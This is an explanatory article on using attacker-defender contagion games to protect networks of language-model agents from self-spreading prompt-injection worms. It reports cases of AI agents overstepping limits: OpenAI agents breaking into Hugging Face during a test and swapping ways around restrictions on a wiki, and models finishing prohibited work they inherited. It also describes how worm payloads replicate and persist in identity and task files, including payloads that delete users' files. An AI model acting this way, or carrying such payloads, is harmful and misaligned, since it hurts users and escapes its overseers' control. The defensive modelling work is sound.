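# Using contagion games between an attacker and a defender to protect networks of language-model agents

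## Self-spreading attacks on agents and the game between seeder and defender

A language-model agent is a language model that runs with tools, memory or messaging and acts over several steps. It might read a mailbox, look up a figure, draft a document and send it to a colleague. Agents in the same organisation read each other's output, so a malicious instruction in one agent's output can copy itself into a second agent and then a third. A contagion game is a mathematical model of this spread with two players. An attacker, called the seeder, chooses where the infection starts, and a defender decides beforehand which agents to protect, with a budget too small to protect them all. Researchers developed these games for problems such as misinformation and counterinsurgency, and the mathematics applies to agents to the extent that its assumptions about contact and infection hold for them.

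### How a payload spreads

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because applications built on language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from outside content, a weakness for which *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues. The owner's request and the text of a downloaded file both reach the model as words, and the words alone don't establish which of them it should follow.

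A self-spreading injection makes the agent that reads it pass on a copy of the injected content (the payload), whereas an ordinary injection affects only that agent. Suppose an analyst asks an office assistant to draft a financial report and supplies a market analysis from the internet as a source. The analysis contains a payload that the analyst cannot see. The assistant reads the payload, retains it while drafting, and writes it into the new report along with the figures. A week later a colleague gives the report to her own assistant as a template, and the cycle repeats. Håkon Måløy demonstrated much the same sequence in Microsoft's Copilot for Word, according to Joos (2026) in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*.

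How long an agent retains the payload varies widely. In the office example, it needs to retain the payload for only a few minutes. In the attack that *AgentWorm* (2026) describes, the agent writes the payload into a configuration file that its software loads at the start of every session, so the infection outlasts the conversation that caused it. The last step, in which another agent reads the payload, may depend on people. *Share-Borne AI Virus* concerns assistants that belong to separate users and have private memories. The payload moves between them only through artifacts, which are documents, posts and other stored items that one agent writes and another may read. Two assistants with no technical connection can infect one another if their owners swap files.

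An agent counts as infected once it holds the payload and can pass it on, whether or not it carries out the harmful act. For example, an assistant without access to money cannot make a fraudulent payment, but its reports can carry the payload to an assistant that can.

### Two models of spread

The contact graph is the network of agents and shared stores in which a link means that content can pass from one to the other. To forecast an infection's spread from this graph, a defender needs a rule for how it crosses the links. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003), which studied the adoption of new products, set out the two rules that much of the later work uses.

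In the independent cascade, a newly infected agent gets one chance to infect each clean agent it has a link to. Each link has its own probability of success, and each attempt is independent of earlier events. An assistant may open the same infected folder many times, so the link's probability has to cover all of those contacts. If each contact infects with probability 0.1 and the assistant makes five, the link's probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, provided the five attempts are independent.

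In the linear threshold model, each link into an agent has a weight, and the weights into any one agent sum to at most 1. Each agent has a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and it becomes infected once the weights of the links from its infected neighbours add up to at least that threshold. If an agent reads four sources, each with weight 0.25, and two of them are infected, its chance of infection is 0.5, the probability that its threshold is at most 0.5. An independent cascade with probability 0.25 on each link would give a similar result, 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The two models differ more when the threshold is known and fixed. For example, an agent that always requires three matching sources stays uninfected until three of its neighbours are infected, and then its infection is certain.

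The cascade model seems to fit the office assistant better, since one document can be enough to infect it. The threshold model suits an agent that compares several drafts and acts only on what most of them contain. In their basic form, both models assume that an infected agent stays infected, which is pessimistic where someone regularly wipes the agents' memories. Kempe and colleagues also treat processes in which nodes can change back.

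Expected spread is the average number of agents infected from a given set of starting points, including the starting points themselves. Kempe and colleagues write it σ(*A*) for a starting set *A*. Suppose an office has sixteen agents. One sorts incoming mail and writes summaries that ten others read, and another drafts reports that the remaining four read. No agent reads what these fourteen readers write, and each link transmits infection with probability 0.5. The expected spread is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 from the mail agent and 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 from the report agent. In larger graphs, where infection can reach an agent by many routes, simulation is used instead of this sum. Kempe and colleagues show that one can flip a coin for every link in advance, keep the links that succeed, and count the agents that the starting set can reach along them. Averaging this count over enough rounds approximates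 σ(*A*) as closely as desired.

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects. If each infected agent's output reaches eight clean agents and each contact infects with probability 0.25, then *R* = 8 × 0.25 = 2. Each round of infections is then about twice the size of the last until clean agents run short. When *R* is below 1, the infection dies out. With *R* = 0.5, one infected agent leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 infections, counting the first.

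However, an average over the whole network can hide a dangerous starting point. The office of sixteen agents has fourteen links, so an agent picked at random infects an average of 14 × 0.5 / 16 ≈ 0.44 others. That looks safe, but an attacker who starts at the mail agent infects five others on average. The game therefore measures damage by the expected spread from the attacker's chosen starting points instead of *R*.

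### The game

The defender protects a set of agents, at most *k* of them. The seeder looks at what remains and picks at most *b* entry points among the unprotected agents. The infection then runs its course. The seeder wants the expected spread to be as large as possible and the defender wants it small, so the defender should choose the set that leaves the seeder's best option as poor as it can be. In symbols, with *V* for the set of agents and *G* for the contact graph:

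$$\min_{D \subseteq V,\; |D| \le k} \;\; \max_{S \subseteq V \setminus D,\; |S| \le b} \;\; \sigma(S \mid G - D)$$

Here *D* is the protected set, *S* is the set of entry points, and *G* − *D* is the graph without the agents in *D* and their links. *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) poses the problem in this form. In its basic model, a protected node can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. A measure that only lowers an agent's chance of infection would leave the agent in the graph with smaller probabilities on its links.

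The inner half of the formula is the seeder's best response, the choice that gains it the most against a given *D*. The best responses in the office of sixteen, with one agent to protect and one entry point, are as follows.

| Protected agent | Seeder's best entry point | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mail agent | 6 |
| Mail agent | Report agent | 3 |
| Report agent | Mail agent | 6 |
| One reader of the mail summaries | Mail agent | 5.5 |
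| One reader of the reports | Mail agent | 6 |

The defender protects the mail agent, so the seeder moves to the next-best place, and the value of the game is 3. A defender who expected the attack to stay at the mail agent would have wrongly put the remaining loss at zero.

Game theorists call this order of play a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a plan first, and the seeder observes it before acting. This assumption is fairly natural for agents, because permissions and cut links stay in place for weeks and a patient seeder may be able to work out some of them from how the system behaves. It is also cautious, because if the seeder knows less, the expected spread is at most the value of the game, provided the defender has the graph and the probabilities right. Incident response follows the opposite order. In *Influence Maximization With Deactivation In Social Networks* (2019), the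 seeder moves first, and the other side sees the starting nodes and then disables some of them. That version suits a defender who can spot an infection at its source, which is hard when the people who handle the payload can't see it.

So far the defender has used a fixed plan, which game theorists call a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, the defender chooses among protection plans at random, with set probabilities. Suppose that each day the defender protects the mail agent with probability 2/3 and the report agent with probability 1/3. The seeder knows these probabilities but not which agent is protected that day, and an attack on a protected agent fails. Starting at the mail agent then yields 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average, starting at the report agent yields 3 × 2/3 = 2, and starting at any reader yields 1. Randomising lowers the seeder's best average result from 3 to 2, and the defender still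 protects only one agent at a time.

The gain depends on keeping the draw secret. If the seeder can find out each day which agent is protected, the same lottery gives an average spread of 3 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 4, which is worse than the fixed plan. *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (2026) assumes that the follower sees the distribution of protection, but not the draw, before choosing. Whether a real attacker is limited in this way depends on how quickly the defender can switch protection and how easily the attacker can probe for it.

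The seeder's gain is exactly the defender's loss, so the game is zero-sum. With mixed strategies, the Stackelberg commitment solution is therefore the same as the plan that minimises the defender's worst-case loss, as *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (2018) notes for a related game, so the defender loses nothing by announcing the probabilities in its mixed strategy.

### Where the game comes from

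The seeder's half of the problem began in marketing, where Domingos and Richardson asked which customers a firm should win over first, say with free samples, so that word of mouth would persuade others. Kempe and colleagues turned this into the influence maximisation problem of finding the *k* starting nodes with the largest expected spread. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. But they proved that a simple greedy method, which adds at each step the node that raises the spread most, reaches at least about 63% of the optimum in both models. An attacker can therefore find good entry points without much computation. When a defender tests a plan against a greedy attacker, the true worst case may be up to about 1.6 times the spread that the greedy attack achieves.

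The defender's half of the game has a longer history in operations research, where it is called network interdiction. One side removes parts of a network to hinder the other's best use of what is left. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) covers these min-max problems, including versions with incomplete information and repeated moves. In a typical example, from *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games* (2021), one side blocks *k* possible facility sites, and a rival then opens facilities at the remaining sites to earn the most from customers within reach. If the facilities are treated as infected agents and the customers as their direct readers, this problem is close to the seeder-defender game with infection limited to one step.

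Security games contributed the idea of a defender who commits first to a deliberately random strategy. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, describe how these games were used to randomise road checkpoints at Los Angeles airport from 2007, and later to schedule air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. In their example with two guards and four targets, the best schedule covers the targets with probabilities of about one half, one third, one half and two thirds. At those rates the attacker expects to gain nothing from any target. Many such games assume that the outcome depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard is there. That assumption fails under contagion, because protecting the mail agent also changes what an attack elsewhere can achieve. Researchers have combined security games with contagion in several ways. *Security Games for Controlling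 Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012) is one example, and in another, *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018), the attacker steers the spread as it unfolds.

The combined game is harder to solve than its parts. Jia and colleagues point out that computing the exact expected spread from even one starting set is intractable under the independent cascade, and that choosing the best starting set is also NP-hard. They add that the defender must anticipate the attacker's choice for every protection plan it considers. A defender who can protect 50 of 1,000 agents has roughly 10⁸⁵ possible plans.

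### What the game needs

The formula needs four inputs, and anyone applying it to a system of agents has to work out each one. The first is the graph. Earlier contagion games assumed that both players knew the graph with certainty, but *Bayesian security games for controlling contagion* (Tsai, Qian and colleagues, 2013) gave them unequal knowledge of it. A link between agents may be a messaging permission, a shared folder or an employee who forwards attachments, and only the first two are likely to appear in a configuration file.

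The second input is a probability for every link and a choice of spread model. The third is a list of protective actions with their costs. Limiting the defender to *k* protected agents assumes that every agent has the same protection cost, which is rarely true, since cutting off the mail agent, for example, stops the mail. Jia and colleagues extend their model to give nodes and links separate costs under one budget, so a defender can block a single link when removing the whole agent would use too much of the budget.

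The last input is the attacker's aim, which can change which agent the defender should protect. The formula assumes a seeder who wants to infect as many agents as possible, but Kempe and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both allow weights that make some nodes count for more. Suppose one of the four readers of the reports can make payments, and the office regards its infection as twenty times as bad as any other. If the defender still protects the mail agent, the seeder starts at the payments agent and causes a loss of 20. If the defender protects the payments agent instead, the seeder's best entry point is the mail agent, with a loss of 6. The choice also depends on what the seeder can do. An agent that reads only internal files may be out of reach as an entry point, which helps the defender. But the attacker in *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* can raise or lower the probabilities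 on a limited number of links as well as choose the starting nodes, and a seeder who can reword a payload to suit its readers would have a similar power.

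## Checking that the threat spreads from agent to agent

These inputs are worth collecting only if a payload moves from one agent to the next. Suppose a malicious document can take over the mail agent, but the mail agent never writes the payload into its summaries. The expected spread from every starting point is then 1, and the contact graph doesn't affect the loss. The defender should protect whichever agents could do the most damage on their own, and doesn't need a contagion game to find them.

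### A test for contagion

A defender can use an isolated copy of the system to test whether the threat spreads from agent to agent, with a harmless payload that adds a marker phrase to a file. The defender plants the payload in one agent and lets that agent do its usual work with a clean second agent. The defender then switches off the first agent, closes every open conversation, and checks whether the second agent infects a third. If it does, it has passed on a working copy of the payload. Finding the marker phrase in the second agent's files is not enough to show this, since the agent may have quoted the payload to warn others.

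A hop is the movement of the threat from one agent to the next. A successful first hop is weak evidence about later ones, because the attacker wrote the text that infected the first agent, while each later agent receives text written by the agent before it. The defender therefore tests a chain of five or ten agents and records the infection rate at each hop. The chain should include everything that normally sits between two agents, such as a summariser or a memory that discards old entries. For the separately owned assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, that includes the person who forwards the file.

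The defender also needs to expose some clean agents to one infected agent and others to two, three or four, then compare how often each group becomes infected. The comparison shows whether the independent cascade model or a threshold model fits better.

### The first demonstrations

Two attacks from 2024 made the idea of an agent worm widely known. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, compromised one user's email assistant and spread the malicious prompt to other users. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, placed an adversarial image in one agent's memory, and the image spread through a simulated population as the agents chatted in pairs. In both attacks, the surrounding software did much of the copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks spread through memory that stores incoming text and images verbatim, so no agent has to adopt the payload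 and decide to pass it on. Such a payload may fail in a system that stores only summaries.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) compared a self-replicating payload with a control that any defender could copy. They arranged agents in a line, with a document reader at the front followed by roles such as summariser and editor, and ran them on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The self-replicating payload instructed each agent to copy it to the next. The control instructed the first agent to pass an instruction to the second, but included nothing to make the second repeat it. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, the control had trouble getting past the second agent, while the self-replicating payload continued down the line.

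When every agent could read the complete message history, the self-replicating payload's success rate was about 20% higher than with partial histories. However, sharing the complete history makes for a poor test of contagion, because the fifth agent can read the original payload even if the fourth ignored it. In the data-theft version of the attack, the control did better than the self-replicating payload when the line had more than three agents. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work of copying the payload, which agents had to do while coordinating a complicated theft.

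They also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, which talked in random pairs. At the start, the payload overwrote one agent's standing instructions. It took an average of 4.7 turns to infect every agent in a town of 10, and about 11 turns in a town of 50. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting all 10 takes at least four turns. The average was close to that minimum, so transmission in the smallest town must have been close to certain.

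This result depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, which the software selected by recency, relevance and an importance score that a language model assigned. The successful payload also manipulated the scoring model into rating it 10 out of 10. Without that addition, GPT-4o rated it 1.94 on average, and the infection died out after three turns, even though the agents and the way they talked were the same. A defender who tests agents with a simpler memory than they have in daily use could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well an attack spreads.

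### Longer chains in 2026

More recent work uses agents that keep files between sessions and can run for long periods without human input. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three open-source frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the maintainers work on fixes. They sent a single message from an ordinary account on a messaging service, and the agent that read it saved its payload in a file of pending tasks. At the next scheduled check for work, the software loaded that file and the agent posted the payload where other agents could read it, with no human action needed after the first message.

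The infection reached three agents in each framework, and also in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. Zha and Wang count each infected agent as a hop, so a three-hop chain may include only two transmissions between agents. They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 100% of single-hop and multi-hop tests, but they don't give the number of attempts, and three successes out of three would be much weaker evidence than 300 out of 300. Both models are also old. The study shows that such chains are possible in real agent software, but it gives a defender little basis for estimating the probability of transmission.

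Papadopoulos and colleagues provide better measurements. In their main experiment, an infected agent meets a clean one, and each gets ten turns to act and exchange messages. The software then wipes the conversation, so the payload survives only if the second agent has saved it in a file. Newly infected agents then meet the next batch of clean ones. To find payloads that spread, the researchers had another language model rewrite candidates over several generations and kept the most successful. Some payloads carried an ideology, while others made the agent perform an action, from writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files.

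The infection rate for the action payloads dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. Most of these payloads included an instruction to copy them exactly, which limited the damage from paraphrase. The ideological payloads were less stable. One began by promoting American dominance and, several hops later, was still spreading but had become advice about the agents' dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. A defender should therefore record infection and harm separately at each hop, since either can persist without the other.

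Where an agent stored the payload made a large difference. Each agent had an identity file that described its character and goals, which the agent could edit. The software inserted this file into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared agents that had saved an action payload in their identity files with agents that had saved it only in ordinary files.

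| Where the sender held the payload | Infected the other agent | Failed on the sender's side | Failed on the receiver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Ordinary files only | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The payload spread about three times as often from identity files as from ordinary ones. Most of the gap comes from senders that never passed it on. An agent that keeps the payload in an ordinary file often starts its next session without opening the file, or opens it and ignores the payload. Among senders that did pass it on, the success rate was 71% (55 of 77) for identity files and 55% (17 of 31) for ordinary files. The agents chose where to save the payload, so the comparison isn't randomised, and the more receptive agents may have chosen the identity file.

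Of the infected agents, 88% had used the identity file, so the average infection rate was 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50 per meeting. At that rate, the reproduction number exceeds 1 once each infected agent meets more than two clean ones. If agents could use only ordinary files, and the 17% rate still applied, the threshold would be about six meetings. Both figures are for payloads that the researchers had selected for their ability to spread.

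Zha and Wang compared two kinds of file that the software loads automatically. Agents complied more often with payloads in task files, which the software presents as a current request, than with payloads in identity and memory files, which it places in the standing instructions. This seems to conflict with the other study, but in that study the agent had to open the ordinary files itself. Together, the studies suggest that a defender should look first for any file that an agent can write and that the software later loads automatically, whatever the file's purpose.

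### Which models resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains. Even when the researchers put the payload directly into its identity file, the model removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its fellows programme, so an independent replication would be useful.

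Agents that resisted one payload sometimes adopted another. The researchers also put six agents to work on a shared coding project, with one of them infected from the start. GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 resisted a payload that called for AI systems to dominate humans, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted it. Benign ideologies, such as a devotion to whales, spread far more widely, and Haiku 4.5 took them up readily. A defender who tests only with a harmless payload may therefore overestimate the risk from a harmful one. Testing only with an obviously harmful payload could lead the defender to underestimate the risk, because an attacker could disguise the harm.

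Infection also depended on the agents' circumstances. It was most common among agents with no task and an empty identity file. Agents with coding work often forgot to pass the payload on, and agents that believed they were on a social network trusted incoming messages less. A short paragraph in the standing instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas stopped the action payloads completely. The researchers then spent 15 generations and more than 150 payloads trying to defeat this warning in Haiku 4.5, but none got past the first hop. They don't rule out that a more sophisticated attack would succeed. Still, a defender who tests a system without such a warning will measure a threat that the real system may not face.

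### Persuasion by a stubborn agent

A group of agents can also come round to an attacker's view without any payload. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study an attacker who controls one agent in a discussion and simply refuses to change its mind. The attacker cannot inject instructions into the others. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people revise their opinions in a group:

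$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

*b* is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and *s* is the belief it started with. *γ* is its attachment to that starting belief, and *α* is the weight it gives its current opinion relative to its peers' opinions. The weights *w* add up to 1 and describe how much it trusts each peer. Abedini and colleagues report that this equation closely matched the behaviour of agents from several model families.

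If the other agents have no attachment to their starting beliefs, an attacker that never changes its view will eventually bring all of them to that view. If they have some attachment, the result is a compromise, and the attacker's share of it depends on its position in the network. Suppose there are ten agents, including the attacker, and the other nine each give equal weight to their own starting belief and to their peers. An attacker at the centre of a star, through whom all the others communicate, supplies 55% of the group's final average opinion. Its share is 19% if everyone talks to everyone with equal trust, and 14% if it sits at the edge of the star.

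Persuasion looks like contagion to an outside observer, because more and more agents repeat the attacker's claim. But once the defender removes the attacker, agents with some attachment to their starting beliefs drift back towards a mixture of those beliefs, whereas an agent that holds a copied payload remains a source of infection. Persuasion also weakens with distance. A half-persuaded agent moves a newcomer only part of the way, but an exact copy of a payload can be as infectious at the fifth hop as at the first.

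Neither of the game's two models of spread describes this process exactly. The linear threshold model is closer if an agent acts only when its opinion passes some level. Otherwise, there may be no clear point at which an agent counts as infected, so the defender should keep the averaging equation and measure damage by how far the group's decision moves.

### Unsafe behaviour that starts without an attacker

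In the cases so far, somebody wanted the behaviour to spread, but an agent can also come up with an unsafe shortcut by itself and leave it where other agents will find it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes that rare accidents of this kind can grow into large failures, because agents that seldom invent a prohibited plan may still follow one that another agent has begun. Even rare accidents become likely when a system makes enough decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing such a plan, then 100,000 independent decisions have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

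The researchers tested the second half of this idea, the willingness to follow. A modified Qwen model with weakened safeguards worked through 20 scenarios, including refunds, medical privacy and software releases, up to the point of a prohibited action. They then gave this unfinished work to another model as if it were its own history, with the message "Continue". Four models caused harm in 0 to 5% of ordinary tasks, and in 40 to 95% of tasks after inheriting the unsafe work. DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out 40% of the same harmful requests when it received them directly and 85% when it inherited them partly completed.

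Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise. Zero harmful outcomes in 20 ordinary tasks is also compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. More importantly for a defender, the experiment covers only one handoff. The second model never had to pass the plan to a third, so the study meets only part of the test for contagion. Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an autonomous cascade. They did find that two supposedly separate evaluation containers, in a common default configuration, could exchange information over a shared network.

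Their proposed model extends the independent cascade by letting infections start spontaneously and agents recover. The bigger change for the game is that nobody picks the starting point, so the defender should average over the places where an accident might begin instead of assuming the worst one. In the office of sixteen agents, a fault that starts at a random agent affects 23/16 ≈ 1.4 agents on average, compared with 6 for an attacker who starts at the mail agent.

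### Telling a cascade from a threshold

For copied payloads, the published experiments favour the independent cascade model but do not prove it. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a clean agent met only one infected agent and still became infected about half the time. This rules out a fixed requirement for two or more infected neighbours, at least for the agents that became infected. The result cannot distinguish the independent cascade from the linear threshold model with random thresholds, because with one infected neighbour each model has a single infection probability, which can be set to match any observed rate.

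The models' predictions diverge as more neighbours become infected. The figures below extend the earlier example of an agent that reads four sources, each with a weight or link probability of 0.25.

| Infected sources | Independent cascade | Linear threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

With two infected sources, the models' predictions differ so little that a defender would need roughly 500 trials to tell them apart reliably, even if the single-source rate were already known. With all four infected, ten trials are usually enough, because one agent that stays clean rules out this threshold model, and ten infections out of ten would happen only about 2% of the time under the cascade model.

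A third possibility is that extra exposure makes no difference. If half the agents always accept a payload and half always refuse it, the infection rate is 50% after one contact and still 50% after ten, where the cascade formula would predict 99.9%. This pattern seems plausible when some agents run on a resistant model and others don't. Giving each type of agent its own probabilities corrects the prediction.

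Some other evidence doesn't distinguish between the two models. The S-shaped growth curve that Lee and Tiwari found in their town would appear under either one, since growth slows whenever clean agents run short. A sudden jump in harm isn't necessarily evidence for the threshold model either. In Wu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm when it inherited 25, 50 or 75% of the unsafe work, but caused harm in 85% of cases when it inherited all of it, including the pending action. The jump came from changing the content of one contact, while the threshold model concerns the number of infected neighbours, which stayed the same throughout.

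### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The largest reported case of agents spreading unsafe behaviour began without a seeder. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In another episode, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways around restrictions.

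These numbers show how many agents took part, but not which agents influenced others. Agents with the same model and similar tasks might find the same board independently, or follow a common clue in their instructions. Wu and colleagues make this point and treat the incidents as a reason to study contagion. To reconstruct a chain of influence, investigators would need to know what each agent had read before it changed its behaviour.

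Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a better place to look for deliberate payloads because its posts are public and dated. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection that ran to 18 March 2026. Removing one large spam campaign left about 700,000 posts. They narrowed these to 35,000 with a keyword search, then used a language model to pick out about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts at self-propagation. Around 400 authors wrote these 2,000 posts.

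A post that asks to be copied counts as an attempt, whether or not any agent complies. To check for compliance, the researchers searched for later posts with the same links, phrases or general content. The most prominent group promoted a forum called m/askmoltys and asked readers to repeat the invitation in all their future posts. Seven accounts, posting at the same regular intervals, produced most of the traffic. A few other agents repeated the message but stopped soon after the seven did, so the payload had travelled one hop at most.

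The one partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, whose posts continued for a short while after its main promoter slowed down. But other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts with its installation instructions, and some of the interest may have come from people who had read about it. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no payload spread successfully from agent to agent on Moltbook. They also built a local imitation of the site, where the methods that had produced infectious payloads for private conversations produced none that spread through posts alone. Unrelated posts diluted the payloads, and the agents' own reposts diluted them further.

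But public posts are only part of what agents exchange. The collection doesn't include private messages or the files on the agents' own machines. In the laboratory chains, private messages carried the payload and identity files preserved it. The keyword search would also have missed a payload with no obvious request to copy it. A company whose agents work mainly through private messages and files can't take much reassurance from Moltbook and would have to run the test on its own system.

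## Mapping which agents can infect which when the links keep changing

Once a defender finds that a payload passes between agents, the next step is to build the contact graph. The defender can draw every link that permissions allow and use the logs to estimate how often agents use each one. Permissions alone would give a graph with many links that never carry anything, since an agent with permission to read 400 folders may open only six. Last month's logs alone would miss the folder that the agent will open for the first time tomorrow. Links that no agent has used for months are good candidates for removal, since cutting them disrupts little work.

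### Drawing the graph

The main channels enter the graph in different ways. In the table below, a skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to learn a task.

| Channel | Where to find it | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Messaging permissions, delivery logs | A link from sender to recipient |
| Shared memory | Database permissions, records of reads and writes | A node for the store, with links from its writers and to its readers |
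| Files | Folder permissions, access logs | A node for each file or folder |
| Skill marketplaces | Lists of installed skills and their versions | A node for each skill, with links from its publisher and to every agent that installs it |
| Public forums | Posting accounts, records of pages fetched | A node for each forum or thread |

Stored items need their own nodes because they outlast the agents that wrote them. If an infected agent leaves a report in a folder on Monday and someone switches the agent off that evening, the report can still infect an agent that reads it on Friday. A graph with links only between agents would miss this risk, because removing the writer would also remove its links.

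An artifact node also makes its readers' infections correlated. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of writing the payload into a file, and every agent that reads the infected file catches it. If the file has ten readers, either all ten are infected or none are, with equal probability. Ten independent links, each with probability 0.5, would also give an average of five infections, but the chance that no reader is infected would be only about 0.1%. Artifact nodes should not count toward the expected spread, which includes only agents, but the defender can protect them, for example by locking a folder.

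Links have a direction because content travels from writer to reader. A monitoring agent that reads every log but writes to no other agent may catch a payload from any of them, but it can't pass one on. Agents with many incoming links are likely to become infected, and an infection that starts at an agent with many outgoing links is dangerous because it can spread directly to many others. A conversation usually needs a link each way, since both the request for help and the reply carry text.

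*Share-Borne AI Virus* uses logs to map which agents can infect which. The researchers drew a link from one agent to another whenever the second read a version of an artifact that the first had written, which gave 1,299 links across 12 runs. They also traced infections back to their likely sources. They had judged the source artifact for 24 of the traced links, and it was infected in 23 of them.

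Some kinds of influence don't belong in the graph. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) lists shared models as one way harm can reach many agents. Two agents running on the same model may be infected by the same payload without either passing it to the other, so the shared model should affect their transmission probabilities instead of adding a link. The paper also describes harm that spreads through market prices. A compromised agent sells, the price drops, and other agents sell for sound reasons. These other agents hold no payload, so isolating infected agents would not stop the fall.

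### The order of contacts

Suppose agent A writes to B on Monday, and B writes to C on Tuesday. If A is infected, the payload can reach C through B. If B instead writes to C on Monday and A writes to B on Tuesday, C has already received its message by the time B becomes infected, so A cannot infect C that week. A graph summed over the week contains the links A→B and B→C in both cases, so C looks equally exposed.

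*Temporal Networks* (2011) calls a route whose contacts happen in the right order a time-respecting path. *Graph Metrics for Temporal Networks* (2013) gives an example in which the summed graph, which combines contacts from all times, has several routes from one node to another. None of them is time-respecting, because the two nodes in between met the destination only before they met the source. Counting the contacts on each link doesn't solve the problem. *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) shows two sequences of contacts that produce the same weighted graph, although only one contains a particular time-respecting path. The defender therefore has to record when contacts happen as well as how many there are.

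The payload must also survive from one contact to the next. *Efficient limited-time reachability estimation in temporal networks* (2019) deals with processes that continue only if the next contact comes within a limited time. For an agent, this limit depends on its memory. If the software wipes B's conversation every night and B has saved nothing, even the first order is safe. If B saves the payload in a file that it loads each morning, the reverse order becomes dangerous as soon as B writes to C again.

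| Order of contacts, repeated each week | B forgets overnight | B keeps the payload |
|---|---|---|
| A to B on Monday, B to C on Tuesday | C is safe | C is exposed on Tuesday |
| B to C on Monday, A to B on Tuesday | C is safe | C is exposed the following Monday |

A stored artifact can restore the path even sooner. Suppose B's message on Monday contains only a link to a shared document. A infects B on Tuesday, B writes the payload into the document, and C opens it on Wednesday. C is exposed when it reads the document, so the defender needs a record of every read as well as every write.

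Zha and Wang call this return of stored content temporal re-entry. Their proposed defence checks important configuration files when an agent writes to them and ordinary working files when an agent reads them back. If nothing reads a file back, its content spreads no further. The attacks in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) failed in three of 20 scenarios across two widely used applications. In two of these failures, the malicious content reached a saved output that no agent automatically read again, although a person could still have reused it.

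When a link passes through filtered memory, the defender should lower the link's probability instead of setting it to zero. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that toxic material continued to influence later behaviour through memories that a classifier had rated as clean. The effect was small but statistically clear.

One way to include timing in the game is to give each agent a separate copy for each day. If A messages B on Monday, a link runs from Monday's copy of A to Monday's copy of B, and B's memory links its Monday copy to its Tuesday copy. Suppose each message infects with probability 0.5 and the payload stays in B's memory overnight with probability 0.8. If B then messages C on Tuesday, A's chance of infecting C is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If B messages C on Monday and A messages B on Tuesday, the chance is zero for that week. The summed graph, which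 ignores order, would give 0.25 in both cases. An agent counts only once towards the expected spread, however many of its copies become infected, and protecting an agent protects all its copies. The 2019 study uses a similar construction, with contacts as the nodes, and can estimate reach in networks with hundreds of millions of contacts.

The answer still applies only to a particular period. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) notes that a path available now may not exist later. It also describes latency, the shortest time something can take to travel between two nodes if it starts at a given moment. The latency from the mail agent to an agent that makes payments is how long the defender might have to notice an attack, and it could be much shorter during office hours than at night.

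### Channels that every agent reads

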